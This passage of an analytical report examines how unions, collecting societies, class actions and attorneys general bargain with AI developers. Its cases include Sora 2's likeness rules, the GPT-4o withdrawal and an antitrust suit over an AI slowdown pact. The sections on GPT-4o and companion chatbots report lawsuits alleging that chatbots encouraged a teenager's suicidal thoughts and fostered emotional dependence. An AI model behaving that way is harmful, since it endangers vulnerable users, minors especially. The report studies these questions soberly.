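It's debatable whether this was capture. Publishers had a formal role in VG Wort and gained from a rule that the law didn't allow. But the rule was public, and some authors' organisations wanted to keep publishers in the society because a joint body could bargain better with manufacturers. A similar dispute could arise over AI licences if a society pays publishers for rights that authors never gave them.

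### The fraud investigation at SGAE

Members can exploit the way a collecting society measures use, as a suspected fraud at the Spanish music society SGAE shows. In June 2017 police arrested 18 people over the scheme, known as *la rueda* ("the wheel"). Investigators believed that composers and television employees had registered slightly altered versions of existing music, some of it long out of copyright. Television stations then played the pieces in the middle of the night, often too quietly for anyone to hear, and SGAE paid royalties for the airtime. Investigators estimated that the scheme earned about €100 million between 2006 and 2011, at the expense of other songwriters.

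SGAE gave members more votes as their royalties rose, so those who profited from night-time music could gain influence over the rules that made it profitable. In 2019 CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, expelled SGAE for a year over problems with its management and how it distributed money. In an earlier investigation, which became public in 2011, police suspected SGAE executives of diverting money to outside companies.

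AI could make this kind of fraud easier. If a society divided an AI licence fee by title, a member could generate thousands of songs and register them all.

### AI companies' money for teachers

An opponent can also win influence openly, by paying for something an intermediary wants. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI. CBS News' *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI* reports that Microsoft will give $12.5 million and OpenAI $10 million over five years, while Anthropic promised $500,000 for the first year. OpenAI says $2 million of its contribution is computing access, technical help and other in-kind support. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the United States.

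Education International's *United States* (2025) quotes the union's president, Randi Weingarten, as saying that teachers must ensure that AI "serves our students and society, not the other way around". Teachers will encounter AI whether or not their union trains them, and most school districts and unions would struggle to pay for a programme of this size.

Critics see a conflict of interest. Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025) raises the possibility that the companies will benefit most. The three donors are paying about $58 per teacher, which would be cheap marketing if the teachers persuaded their schools to buy the donors' products. Teachers also have reason to worry about their jobs. Fortune (2025) describes a training workshop in San Antonio where AI graded classwork instantly and one teacher asked whether it would replace them.

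The AFT has since bargained with two of its donors. In September AFT (2026) announced that Microsoft had accepted "legally enforceable" safety and privacy standards for schools, and in November AFT (2026) announced a binding agreement with Anthropic. World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union signed the standard with a company that funds its academy. The union does have a conflict of interest, though the site is hostile to union leaders generally.

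Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026) reports that the children's advocacy group Fairplay praised the Microsoft deal but asked whether schools should use AI products at all. A union that runs an academy with AI companies' money can bargain hard over privacy, but would find it awkward to campaign to keep AI out of classrooms. The money could therefore affect which demands the union makes, even if the union pursues those demands just as hard.

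The union hasn't become a reliable ally of the industry. A week after the Microsoft announcement, AFT (2026) asked the US Treasury secretary to investigate the AI sector's debts, which it saw as a threat to members' pensions. This is good evidence against simple capture, though a letter about financial risk doesn't show that the union would oppose its donors over schools. Comparing the Microsoft and Anthropic agreements in detail would help. Microsoft pledged 25 times as much as Anthropic gave for the first year, so noticeably weaker obligations on Microsoft would be suspicious.

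American law has prohibited employers from funding unions since 1935, with some exceptions, because companies used to set up unions that they controlled. The ban doesn't stop AI companies from paying for the AFT's academy, since they don't employ the union's teachers. But company money for training can end up with union officials. In 2021 Fiat Chrysler's American company pleaded guilty to conspiring to pay more than $3.5 million to officials of the United Auto Workers, partly through a training centre that the company funded. There is no evidence of anything similar at the AFT, which has made its donors and their contributions public. A union could reduce the remaining risk by taking such money only through an independent fund that chose the trainers and products.

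### What the remedies stop and what they cost

Judicial review works best against excessive fees, because a judge can compare a fee with the hours the lawyers worked. Judges find it much harder to tell whether a settlement is too small. By the time they see it, the class lawyers and the defendant both want approval, so neither has much reason to point out the settlement's weaknesses. Review can also take years. Vogel won his first judgment against VG Wort in 2012 and the final one in 2016.

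Disclosure takes less effort and helps against secret deals. The firms in the Anthropic case answered Alsup's questions within a week. *California Federal Court Orders Disclosure Of Side Deals* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, suggests that a defendant should look for such deals before it settles, since they could delay approval. But disclosure works only if the answers are honest and someone acts on them. The number of owners who had left the class rose from 86 in mid-January 2026 to 350 by the deadline in February. Alsup's memorandum may have contributed, but people often wait until a deadline is close.

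An independent audit can catch theft and payments that break the rules, but it is much less useful when the rules are the problem. VG Wort followed its distribution plan when it paid publishers, and Spanish television stations did broadcast the night-time music. To detect the suspected fraud at SGAE, an auditor would have had to ask how many people were listening. EU law already requires collecting societies to publish audited accounts every year, and members pay for this through higher deductions.

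When intermediaries compete, people can compare them and switch. But competing class lawyers make reverse auctions possible, and competing pools of creators lose bargaining power because a developer can play them off against one another. Rivals may also mislead people. The law firm ClaimsHero advertised to owners in the Anthropic case as if it would help them claim their money, but signing up took them out of the settlement. It withdrew the advertisements after the appointed lawyers complained to the court.

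Leaders have less room to treat members badly when members can easily leave, and EU law lets members withdraw their rights from a collecting society with no more than six months' notice. But the largest members gain most from this, since they can threaten to leave unless they get special treatment. *Anthropic Judge Rebuffs Bid For 'Sweeter' Part Of $1.5B Deal* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that a Canadian publisher's lawyer contacted Anthropic to seek better terms than the rest of the class. Judge Alsup answered that the publisher could leave the class but could not "seek a sweeter deal than other class members". A collecting society could adopt the same rule, though it might then lose its most valuable catalogues and much of its leverage.

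Elected boards are the most direct answer to Michels, but leaders have an advantage if they control the election process. At the United Auto Workers, convention delegates used to choose the top officers, and one group held power for decades. After the corruption scandal, members voted to elect the officers directly, and in 2023 they narrowly replaced the president. Only about 14 percent of members returned ballots, but the election still changed the leadership because a challenger could appeal to members without winning over the delegates. Board elections at a collecting society protect small members less if only the highest earners can stand, as at GEMA.

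## From payment to influence over what AI systems do

An intermediary with honest leaders may still win only money. The Anthropic settlement paid authors about $3,000 per book but didn't change Claude, and authors who object to Claude's outputs would have to sue again. Behaviour terms, which govern what an AI system does or where people use it, are harder to win than payment.

### Why behaviour is harder to bargain over

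Two groups that disagree over $30 million can split it in any proportion, and neither has to care how the other spends its share. But a developer usually serves the same model to everyone. If parents persuade the developer to stop its chatbot from describing violence, a crime novelist who wasn't consulted loses something she pays for.

Developers also have a reason to offer cash rather than change their systems. Suppose a group wants a change that would cost the developer $100 million, or 1 percent of a product's $10 billion revenue. If the group would accept $5 million to drop the demand, the developer saves $95 million by paying.

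This problem is smaller when the change is narrow. Blocking videos of one actor costs a developer almost nothing, because few customers subscribe to see him. Developers can also vary a system's behaviour by country, age or account setting, so a term that suits one group doesn't always have to apply to everyone else.

Breaches are difficult to detect too. An author can see whether her payment has arrived, but an outsider who wants to check a chatbot can only send it prompts and read the answers. If a model breaks a term in one answer out of 10,000, a tester who sends 1,000 prompts has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a breach, and needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance. Yet if users send ten million such prompts a day, the model breaks the term about 1,000 times daily. Outsiders know even less about training data, so they mostly have to trust the developer's records.

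Developers also release new models every few months, and testing one version gives little information about the next. The Munich court's injunction against Suno, for example, was based on versions the company had already replaced.

### Four kinds of behaviour terms

Terms on training inputs limit the data a developer can use. Output terms limit what the system produces, and terms on use limit where and for which tasks people can use it. Information and audit terms require the developer to disclose information or let outsiders check it.

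| Institution | Training inputs | Outputs | Places of use | Information and audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting society | Court ban on Suno copying six songs for training | Court ban on Suno distributing versions of those songs | Licences for particular settings, such as Danish primary schools | Disclosure of Suno's revenue from infringing songs |
| Class action | Destruction of Anthropic's pirated books | No major example | No major example | Anthropic's written confirmation that it has destroyed the files |
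| Union | Notice when studios license scripts or performances for training | Consent rules for replicas of actors | Limits on synthetic performers; closure of Politico's report builder | Notice before an employer introduces new AI tools |
| Consumer association | An 11-month delay to Meta's training, won together with regulators | Changes to an AI teddy bear after bad publicity | An Italian order against DeepSeek after a complaint | No major example |
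| Data trust | None from a major developer | None from a major developer | None from a major developer | None from a major developer |

Input terms can leave a system unchanged. For example, if Anthropic's account of its training is right, destroying the pirated files has no effect on its commercial models.

Unions have seldom won terms from AI developers themselves. One exception came in October 2024, when Ethovox, a company building a voice model, signed an agreement with SAG-AFTRA and accepted the union's rules on AI. A small company that needs actors to record for it has good reason to sign, but the largest developers have less reason because they have many other sources of speech.

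Vincent and colleagues think that people who worry about AI safety should support collective bargaining over data. They argue that developers who work closely with data coalitions would understand their systems better and could predict more of the harm those systems might cause. This is plausible for training data, since a developer that negotiates for medical records learns where they came from. But a coalition bargains for its members, and the terms they want won't necessarily make the system safer for other people.

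### How OpenAI changed Sora 2

The most prominent terms governing AI outputs that a union has helped win from a large developer apply to Sora 2, OpenAI's model for generating short videos with sound. OpenAI released it on 30 September 2025 in an invitation-only app. Users could put real people in videos only if those people had opted in, but they could use fictional characters unless the copyright owner opted out.

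Neither rule worked well. Cartoon Brew reported that users quickly made videos of characters from *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Sora also generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. He reported this to his union, SAG-AFTRA.

The people who complained wanted different things:

- The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility and wanted immediate action.
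- Talent agencies wanted their clients to control whether they appeared in videos and to receive payment if they did.
- SAG-AFTRA wanted consent in advance. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told NPR (2025) that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material themselves.

OpenAI made its first concession on characters. On 3 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more detailed control, similar to the opt-in rule for real people. They would be able to specify how their characters could be used, "including not at all" (Altman, in *Sora update #1*). He also said OpenAI would try to share revenue with those who allowed their characters to appear.

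OpenAI, Cranston, the union, two talent agencies and the agencies' trade association announced the change for actors in a joint statement on 20 October. According to SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for the videos of Cranston, strengthened the safeguards against copying people who had not opted in, and promised to deal quickly with complaints. All the parties supported the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would give people a federal right to control digital replicas of themselves.

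The studios' leverage was copyright law. Cartoon Brew reported that, by the time Altman announced the change on characters, agencies and studios had already told clients to opt out and lawyers were predicting lawsuits. The prospect of statutory damages made the threat of lawsuits serious. The Motion Picture Association's public protest can't have caused the change, because it came three days after the announcement.

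SAG-AFTRA had less to threaten OpenAI with. It had no contract with the company, and its members couldn't strike against a developer that didn't employ them. But it had a famous member with a sympathetic complaint. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* quotes Cranston as saying he was concerned for all performers, not just himself. The union was also asking for little, because OpenAI already had an opt-in policy and only had to make it work.

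The joint statement gave actors little they could enforce. It set no penalties and gave nobody a right to inspect Sora's filters. If OpenAI had broken its promise, an actor could have sued under state laws that protect people's names and faces, and the Federal Trade Commission could have treated the broken promise as deceptive. Studios could have sued for copyright infringement. But they could all have done this without the statement.

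The opt-in rule protected all living people, including those who had never heard of SAG-AFTRA, but it was less useful to people without an agent or a union to notice a fake and get OpenAI's attention. It also left out many of the dead. OpenAI let users depict historical figures and stopped videos of Martin Luther King Jr. only after his estate complained about disrespectful ones.

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, but not the faces or voices of actors. Three months later OpenAI announced it was closing Sora. The actors' statement was about Sora 2, so the union may have to make its case again when another company releases a similar model.

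### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users can sometimes change a product without an intermediary. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many users liked for its warm manner. They complained on Reddit and other sites, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and Altman promised plenty of notice if the company withdrew it again.

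These users had no mandate to speak for anyone else and no legal right to a particular model. They had some leverage because they could stop paying, and OpenAI still had the model and could easily put it back. The concession didn't last. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead.

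The protesters were asking OpenAI to preserve some of the qualities of GPT-4o that families suing the company considered dangerous. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and was designed to make users emotionally dependent. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. More families filed similar lawsuits that November.

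An organised group of users wouldn't have resolved this conflict. It would probably have represented the people who loved GPT-4o, not the families, since those users had the strongest reason to join. OpenAI alone decided between the two sides, using information about its users that neither side could check.

### Lawsuits and attorneys general over companion chatbots

Parents who sue over a chatbot act for their own family under ordinary liability law. They don't need a class or association, because the harm to each family is large enough to justify a separate lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, without publishing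 the terms.

Both developers changed their products while such cases were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Character.AI banned open-ended conversations for under-18s that November. The lawsuits probably contributed, but regulators and legislators were also pressing the companies.

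State attorneys general were among them. Most are elected, and they can investigate and sue companies under state consumer protection laws without finding a client or certifying a class. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. A similar group wrote again in December and asked for independent audits whose findings the testers could publish without the company's approval. These letters don't oblige a company to do anything, but the officials who sign them can go to court. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026.

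A California law that took effect that month created firmer obligations. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone harmed because an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law also covers new models, so parents don't have to renegotiate after every release.

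These measures also affect people who never complained. Adults may have to prove their age, and some teenagers lose a chatbot they found helpful. Legislators at least have to answer to both groups at elections, while a parent who settles privately has no duty to consider either.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had much more leverage over OpenAI in 2025 because the company needed their cooperation. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, which wanted to reorganise its business to raise money more easily. The non-profit was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters in California. In both states, the attorney general supervises charities and can go to court to protect their assets and purpose.

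Former employees, California charities and other critics urged the two officials to intervene. They had no vote in OpenAI and would have struggled to sue, because American law generally leaves the enforcement of a charity's purpose to the attorney general. OpenAI abandoned its original plan to end the non-profit's control in May 2025 after discussions with both offices. The attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go ahead on 28 October, on several conditions:

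1. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company and can remove them.
2. The directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not its shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.
3. A safety committee of the foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release.
4. OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

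California also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

A refusal would have cost OpenAI a lot, because part of an investment promised by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year. No union or consumer association has had comparable power over a developer's whole business. But these officials couldn't use the same power over most developers, which have never been charities.

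The conditions specify who makes safety decisions but not what those decisions must be. This helps the conditions stay relevant as models change, but it also means that OpenAI can comply even if the committee never stops a release. The public can't attend the committee's meetings or appeal its decisions, and must rely on two officials, each elected by the voters of a single state, to notice if the committee stops doing its job.

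### The subscribers' lawsuit against a slowdown

On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies broke the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their models more slowly than they would have in competition. Their claim, made on behalf of chatbot subscribers, could make a much larger group of people less safe.

Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had called for developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that work on preventing harm needs time to keep up with AI's growing abilities, and listed dangers including cyberattacks, bioterrorism and losing control of AI systems. He thought the government should issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. The leaders of AI work at the other three companies responded favourably the same day. According to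 Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) describes a proposed class action whose plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers across the United States, though a judge would first have to certify the class. Class waivers could be an obstacle, at least for OpenAI's customers.

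The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. If slower progress made a subscription worth $1 less per month for a year, each subscriber would lose $12 and could win $36, or $360 million in total for ten million subscribers. Companies of this size could afford that. The injunction would matter more, because it would affect people who had never subscribed. Subscribers who prefer slower progress might not be able to avoid it either, since the federal rule gives members no right to leave a class that a judge certifies only to seek an injunction.

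The plaintiffs object to rivals setting the pace privately, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, goes further and argues that leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies could be catastrophic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

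Two American antitrust cases give some support to this suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable.

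The case for cooperation begins with the free-rider problem, which affects developers too. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and makes the world only slightly safer. Employees of several leading developers acknowledged this pressure in a joint statement in July 2026, which Huamani quotes. An agreement could let all developers slow down without any losing ground to the others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust cases may deter such cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial.

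The defendants can also argue that they never made an agreement. Stan reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents. American courts require more than evidence that competitors behaved alike, and companies that see the same danger may respond similarly. OpenAI's work with its rivals might have concerned safety tests rather than the speed of development. But a court could infer an agreement from a public proposal followed by public acceptance.

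If the plaintiffs prove that the companies agreed on a slower pace, precedent seems to favour them. Antitrust courts look mainly at effects on competition, so they may give no weight to a lower risk of catastrophe. That would make the result a poor guide to whether AI should slow down. The subscribers' losses are real but small. The people who might benefit from a slowdown include billions who aren't in the class and who haven't authorised the companies to act for them.

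Government guidance could resolve some of the conflict. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Lawfare has published a proposal for safe harbours modelled on an existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Such measures could protect joint safety tests, but an agreement among developers to limit how fast models improve is much closer to what antitrust law prohibits.

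An exemption for a slowdown also has little political support. Huamani quotes Republican senator Josh Hawley saying "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration sees the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Legislation that set the same safety requirements for every developer would avoid the need for an exemption, since companies don't break antitrust law by obeying a limit Congress imposes.

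### Four conditions for effective behaviour terms

A group that wants to change an AI system needs a legal right to refuse something, or an ally who has one. Copyright gave the studios such a right against OpenAI, and charity law gave one to the two attorneys general, but GPT-4o's users had none. The NO FAKES Act would strengthen the position of actors and ordinary people whose faces a model can copy. It would not help parents who object to how a chatbot talks to their teenager. Those parents need a duty of care towards minors, or a specific law like California's.

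The group also needs information to detect breaches. Finding a rare breach takes thousands of prompts. Software can send them cheaply, but they must resemble real use, the tester has to repeat the test for every new version, and the developer must not block her account. An agreement could therefore give an independent tester access before each release, along with records of complaints and filter failures. The tester should be able to publish the results, as the attorneys general proposed, because otherwise the developer could hide bad results.

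Someone must be able to enforce the term for as long as the product exists. The agreement should cover successor models by name or by function, and specify who hears complaints and the penalty for a breach. SAG-AFTRA could have asked OpenAI to accept arbitration and a fixed payment for each unauthorised replica, much as it bargains with studios. Regulators have stronger tools, such as Federal Trade Commission orders, which often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments, with fines for violations.

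The hardest condition to meet is a fair way to settle conflicts between affected groups. Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by using different settings for different users, such as stricter rules for minors' accounts. If a term must apply to everyone, the people it would restrict need a chance to object before it takes effect. People outside the class don't get that chance in ordinary class settlements.

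American antitrust law has a better procedure under the Tunney Act of 1974. The Justice Department must publish a proposed civil antitrust settlement, normally accept comments for at least 60 days, and respond to them. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. Legislators could require something similar when an intermediary and a developer ask a court to approve terms that would change a widely used model. Parents, novelists and subscribers could then comment on the same proposal. Organised groups would still send most of the comments, for the reasons Olson gave, so the court might also need a survey of users who had not commented.
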